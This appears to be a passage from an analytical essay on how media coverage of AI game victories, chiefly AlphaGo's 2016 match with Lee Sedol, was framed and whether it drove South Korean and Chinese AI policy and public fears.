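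A small change in probability can matter when the possible harm is severe. A rise in probability from 10% to 18% wouldn't justify announcing that a model is dangerous, but it could easily justify running a cyber test a month earlier, because the burden of testing is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

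## How press coverage reached the public and governments

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 made the front page of *The New York Times* and shocked South Korea. Two days after the last game, South Korea's president announced about $860 million in AI spending. Sixteen months later, China published a national AI plan, which people often explain as a reaction to AlphaGo. The match is the best case for studying how a company's demonstration affects headlines, public beliefs and government decisions.

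### From the demonstration to the headline

A company that arranges a match between its program and a champion controls much of what journalists see. Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that IBM and Google DeepMind benefited from presenting their programs in a "neutral and non-harmful environment". Viewers can marvel at a machine that beats a champion at a board game without worrying that it will hurt anyone. The promotion can still include some menace, as when advertising for Kasparov's match against Deep Blue used the red eye of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

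*The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) borrows the term "spectacular intelligence" from earlier research on Deep Blue. A program has spectacular intelligence when an audience accepts its public performance as proof of intellect. Broadcasters help persuade the audience by introducing the players and telling viewers what to look for. The company that built the program also has to explain why it spent so much money on a game. IBM did this by listing other uses for Deep Blue's technology, including drug development and managing nuclear arsenals, and DeepMind later made similar claims about drug discovery and protein folding.

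Some of the exaggeration starts with the company, before journalists write about the result. To justify the cost, the company has to claim that the result matters outside the game, which is the claim a game provides the least evidence for. DeepMind's claim about proteins turned out well, because the company later built AlphaFold, but nobody watching AlphaGo play in March 2016 could have checked it.

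Reporters had few sources on AlphaGo besides DeepMind. According to Minocher, news media relied on the company's own publications to make sense of the program, which others could not test.

Some reports got even simple facts wrong. Gleiser's *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?* quotes the *Independent*'s report that Google's computer had beaten "the best human in the world". Its opponent, Lee, was fifth in the world on one ranking, though Go rankings don't always agree. Other coverage of the match was quite sober. A *Guardian* headline called Britain's health service a much bigger challenge for DeepMind than Go. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), a list of media mentions, includes one *Independent* headline about a "shock 4-1 victory" and another that described AlphaGo as "a long way from being human", so readers of a single newspaper could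 get quite different impressions depending on which article they saw.

Errors in accounts of a match can take years to correct. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that it became the most famous of the match. Several academic accounts say that Lee stepped out for a cigarette after this move, which makes it look as if the move drove him from the room. Minocher, drawing on a detailed 2023 study of the game, notes that Lee had gone out before AlphaGo played it.

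By the time of that study, the move was being presented to the public as part of a much larger story about AI. In 2019 the Barbican Centre, a London arts venue, featured the AlphaGo film in an exhibition on AI. The exhibition material quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind calling the move perhaps the first glimpse of a "bright and bold future". A correction about a cigarette break, published in an academic journal, is unlikely to reach many of the people who saw the film.

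Go players reinterpreted AlphaGo's play for themselves rather than simply accepting DeepMind's account, as Minocher found by examining American Go Association newsletters and more than 800 posts on an online Go forum from 2016 to 2020. An alternative program that outsiders could run, Leela Zero, also emerged. This kind of access matters for corrections, because researchers needed it to find KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, years after the headlines about the match with Lee.

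### What researchers mean by a frame

Studies of the coverage look for frames. A frame is a way of selecting and emphasising facts that encourages a particular interpretation. Porlezza (2019), in *Between Dystopia to Euphoria*, uses a standard definition by the communication researcher Robert Entman, in which a frame has four elements:

1. What the problem or subject is.
2. Who or what is responsible for it.
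3. Whether the people or things involved are good or bad.
4. What should be done.

Two articles can report AlphaGo's 4–1 win correctly and still draw different conclusions from it. One might say that it shows machines overtaking people, that the program is a threat and that governments should restrict such systems. Another might say that it shows Korean companies falling behind, that past underinvestment is to blame and that the government should spend more. Checking the articles' facts would not reveal this difference.

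Porlezza studied articles from six outlets, including *The New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and two German-language newspapers, and coded each for features such as the main topic, the main actor, the risks and the benefits. Cluster analysis, a statistical method, then grouped articles with similar features into four frames.

| Frame | Deep Blue, May 1997 to December 2000 | AlphaGo, March 2016 to November 2018 |
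|---|---|---|
| AI and dystopia | 22 articles (64.7%) | 20 articles (28.2%) |
| Human versus computer | 1 (2.9%) | 24 (33.8%) |
| Economy | 4 (11.8%) | 16 (22.5%) |
| Research into AI | 7 (20.6%) | 11 (15.5%) |
| Total | 34 | 71 |

Porlezza concludes that the coverage became more nuanced and focused less on social risks. Because there were so few articles, the size of the fall in the share of dystopian ones is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 17 to 56 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

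The method may explain some of the fall, however. Having Deep Blue as the main actor helped define the dystopia cluster, and having AlphaGo as the main actor helped define the "human versus computer" cluster, so an article about Deep Blue was more likely to end up in the dystopia cluster for that reason alone. The Deep Blue sample also starts on the day that match ended, whereas the AlphaGo sample starts with the first game, when newspapers naturally write about the contest. Leaving out the "human versus computer" articles reduces the fall from about 37 points to 24.

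The number of dystopian articles hardly changed, although the AlphaGo period was about 11 months shorter. These outlets published roughly one every two months after Deep Blue and slightly more after AlphaGo. If the samples are reasonably complete, a regular reader saw about as many frightening articles as before, along with many more of other kinds.

In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compares the stories told about the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches in newspapers, magazines, books, live broadcasts and documentaries. According to Bory, IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humanity, whereas DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent, non-humanlike partner that people could learn from.

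Minocher objects that much of the AlphaGo coverage still pitted man against machine. Porlezza's figures support this objection, since "human versus computer" was the most common frame for AlphaGo. AlphaGo also depended on a lot of hardware, and it was hardly transparent, since outsiders couldn't examine it. But Bory's contrast describes the companies' messages well, and the message of partnership may have reached the press alongside the older story of a contest.

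Coverage also differed between countries. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. The researchers attribute this to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go. That is plausible, but counting articles can't show whether the cause was culture or something else, such as the different relationship between the press and the government in each country.

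Apocalyptic stories made up only a small part of AI coverage. *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched for four rhetorical frames in 125,567 articles that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. It recorded 480 uses of a "Killer Robots" frame and over three times as many (1,702) of an "AI Competition" frame, which presents AI as a race between rivals. Even if each "Killer Robots" use came from a different article, those articles would make up about 0.4% of the total, though an article can be alarming without using any of the four frames. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that business was one of the main topics in AI coverage by five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018.

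### South Korea's "AlphaGo shock"

South Korea reacted strongly because the match was in Seoul and the loser was a national star. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeats a Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI and quotes a Go correspondent who said the mood after one defeat was so gloomy that many people drank.

On 17 March 2016, South Korean President Park Geun-hye announced new spending on AI research of roughly $170 million per year for five years, until 2020. She also announced a council to recommend changes to the country's research system. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes a report in *Nature*, in which Park calls Korea "ironically lucky" because "we have learned the importance of AI before it is too late".

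Park herself named the match as a cause, and the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* also describes the science ministry's AI strategy as a response to public attention after Lee's defeat. But a government can't design a five-year programme in two days, and it had several reasons to link existing work to a widely discussed event. The dates help to distinguish the work already under way from the response to the match.

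| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A government agency publishes a report on moving from the mobile era to the AI era |
| 19 January 2016 | A state research institute presents ideas at a policy seminar on making Korea more competitive in AI |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol |
| 17 March 2016 | Park announces the AI spending |
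| May 2016 | Ministries and private experts form a joint council on the "intelligent information society" |
| 27 December 2016 | The government publishes a long-term plan across all ministries |

The January seminar took place before the public knew that AlphaGo existed. On 15 March, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the science ministry had "decided to speed up its work" and would support a private AI institute in the first half of the year. This wording suggests that some of the work was already under way, though it doesn't prove that the ministry had planned the whole package. A separate ETNews article on the government's 2016 technology strategy mentions two AI projects that research institutes were already developing, Exo-Brain for language and Deep View for images.

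The amount of extra money the match produced is also uncertain. In its first report, quoted by Behind the Black, *Nature* wrote that it was "not immediately clear" whether the funding was new. If part of the $860 million came from existing budgets, the match increased spending by less than that amount.

Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University quoted in the NZ Herald, said that officials hadn't paid much attention to AI before the match, and that investing in it became "a popular government catchphrase" afterward. This is compatible with the dates above, because a government can have reports, seminars and a few research projects on a subject without treating it as a priority. Korea already had some AI policy, but the match probably made AI a higher priority and brought the announcement forward.

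Some of the language also predates the match. *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) studies two buzzwords that people used afterwards, "AlphaGo shock" and "the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The World Economic Forum had promoted the second at its Davos meeting in January 2016, before the match in March. Park applied it to the match when she called AI the fourth industrial revolution in her speech.

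South Korea responded to AlphaGo by trying to catch up with the people who had built it, which had little to do with protecting people from dangerous AI. On 16 March, Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *The AlphaGo shock* complained that Korean industry relied too much on hardware such as memory chips, and called for a long-term national plan. Park's "too late" apparently referred to the same fear of falling behind. She also said that AI could be "a blessing for human society". Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* turned the response into a joke about machines taking over, although the money was for building more AI.

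### China's plan and the "Sputnik moment"

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie in China less than two months earlier. In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business in China, popularised calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which shocked the United States into spending far more on science and space.

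The match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 came early enough to have influenced the plan. The match against Ke Jie can't have started it, because late May 2017 left too little time to draft a national strategy with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and get it through the government.

China's government was already interested in AI before AlphaGo's victories. In July 2015, the State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines listed AI as one of 11 areas for action, three months before AlphaGo first beat a professional and eight months before it beat Lee. In May 2016, several Chinese ministries published a three-year plan for the AI part of those guidelines. AlphaGo may have affected the plan's timing or ambition, but the plan carried out a policy from the previous year. In the 2017 plan, the State Council gave its own reasons, including international competition, economic growth and national security.

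None of this rules out a large effect. Officials could have had a modest AI policy in 2015 and decided after AlphaGo that it needed to be much bigger. Showing this would require evidence such as drafts from before and after the match, or accounts from the people who wrote them. Close timing and a memorable comparison are not enough, particularly when the comparison came after the plan.

AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia’s “Sputnik Moment”?* uses web-search data over time to argue that AlphaGo's match against Lee caused the unusually high interest in AI in countries with historical ties to Chinese culture. This explanation is reasonable because Go is popular and prestigious in these countries. But searches measure public curiosity, which doesn't show why the State Council approved a plan 16 months later.

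The "Sputnik" story also fits an older way of writing about China. Martin (2019) begins with Ke Jie's defeat, then studies news coverage of China's AI ambitions and finds that it relies on and reinforces the idea of a "China threat". Martin doesn't claim that this coverage caused American policy, but a reader who is told that one board game set off a Chinese race for AI supremacy may well conclude that other countries must race too.

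The governments of China and South Korea both went on to promote AI development after AlphaGo, even though their countries' newspapers seem to have covered the program differently. Some Korean headlines were frightening, while Chinese coverage was less likely than American coverage to present AlphaGo as a threat. Public fear of machines was therefore probably not the main reason for either policy. Concern about economic and strategic competition explains both policies better.

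### What the public came to believe

There is much less evidence about ordinary readers. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 60% of people feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% feared that it would destroy humanity. The survey appeared in the week the match ended, but many respondents had probably answered before Lee lost, because the association needed time to collect and analyse the answers. The survey is therefore better evidence that these fears were already common than that AlphaGo caused them. Conn also mentions news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid, but gives no measurements from before and after the match.

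*Us vs. Them* (2017) is based on interviews with 22 people who had followed the match. They tended to speak of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and dreaded that it might return as a threat to their existence. The interviews help explain how people reason about a program they have watched beat a person, but they can't show how common the fear was. Even if the 22 had been a random sample and half had expressed it, the true share of the population could have been anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

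A survey that could detect an effect would have to be much larger. Suppose 36% of people feared that AI would destroy humanity before a match and 41% feared it afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to survey about 1,500 people before the match and another 1,500 after it, so they would have to plan the study in advance. Even then, other AI news from the same week could have caused the change.

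In a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev randomly assigned people to read articles that presented AI in one of two ways common in the news. One emphasised social progress, and the other compared AI to Pandora's box. The framing seems to have affected readers' positive feelings more than their other opinions about AI. If this pattern is general, an exciting or frightening headline may change how readers feel without much changing what they think AI can do.

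No published experiment seems to have tested this with stories about games, including those of 2025 and 2026. Researchers could run a simple one in which one group reads the headline that AI agents had beaten Minecraft, a second reads the same headline with the 605 deaths and the Easy setting, and a third reads a version that describes the agents as determined or fearless. Everyone would then estimate how well the agents could run a small business or break into a company's network. Researchers could compare the first two groups to measure the effect of leaving out the conditions, and use the third to measure the effect of human-like wording.

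Until someone measures how game headlines affect public opinion, claims that they have made people much more afraid of AI, or much too confident in it, are mostly guesses. Studies of coverage are good evidence of what newspapers printed, but readers can ignore an article, disbelieve it or forget it.

### Alarm and false reassurance

Press coverage can make AI seem more or less capable than it is. Musk's warning after the Dota 2 match and the headlines about Astra's 99.9% encouraged readers to read too much into a game, while the story of ChatGPT losing to an Atari chess program encouraged them to underestimate the chatbot. Coverage that understates AI's abilities gets less criticism because it doesn't cause panic.

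Porlezza was already concerned about misplaced confidence in 2019. Of the main types of source in the articles, 71% were scientists, mostly computer scientists. Porlezza thought the sources were dominated by people with reason to promote the new AI applications they worked on, and concluded that an uncritical view of AI's benefits had become a bigger danger in the news than dystopian stories. That conclusion would go too far if it meant fear had disappeared, since dystopian articles were about as frequent as before. But Porlezza identified a real weakness in coverage that relies on developers for both the facts and their interpretation.

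False reassurance is probably the more harmful error when a severe danger exists, because people discover the mistake only after the harm has begun. A false alarm usually does less harm, but people who have heard several times that a game result means machines are about to take over may take less notice when a cyber test gives a much better reason for concern. Alarm can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea led to more investment in AI, and it would be hard to argue that this made anyone safer from AI.

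Safety decisions often don't have to depend on the headline. If a test costs one-hundredth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth running whenever the chance of that harm is above 1%. Someone who already puts the chance at 10% should run the test whether or not the model has finished Pokémon.

No government appears to have responded to a game result in 2025 or 2026 as South Korea did in 2016, and no legislator seems to have based an AI law on one. One likely reason is that officials now have more relevant evidence. In March 2016, a game of Go was the most impressive public evidence about AI that many ministers had seen. The UK government can now look at how many of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack a model completes.
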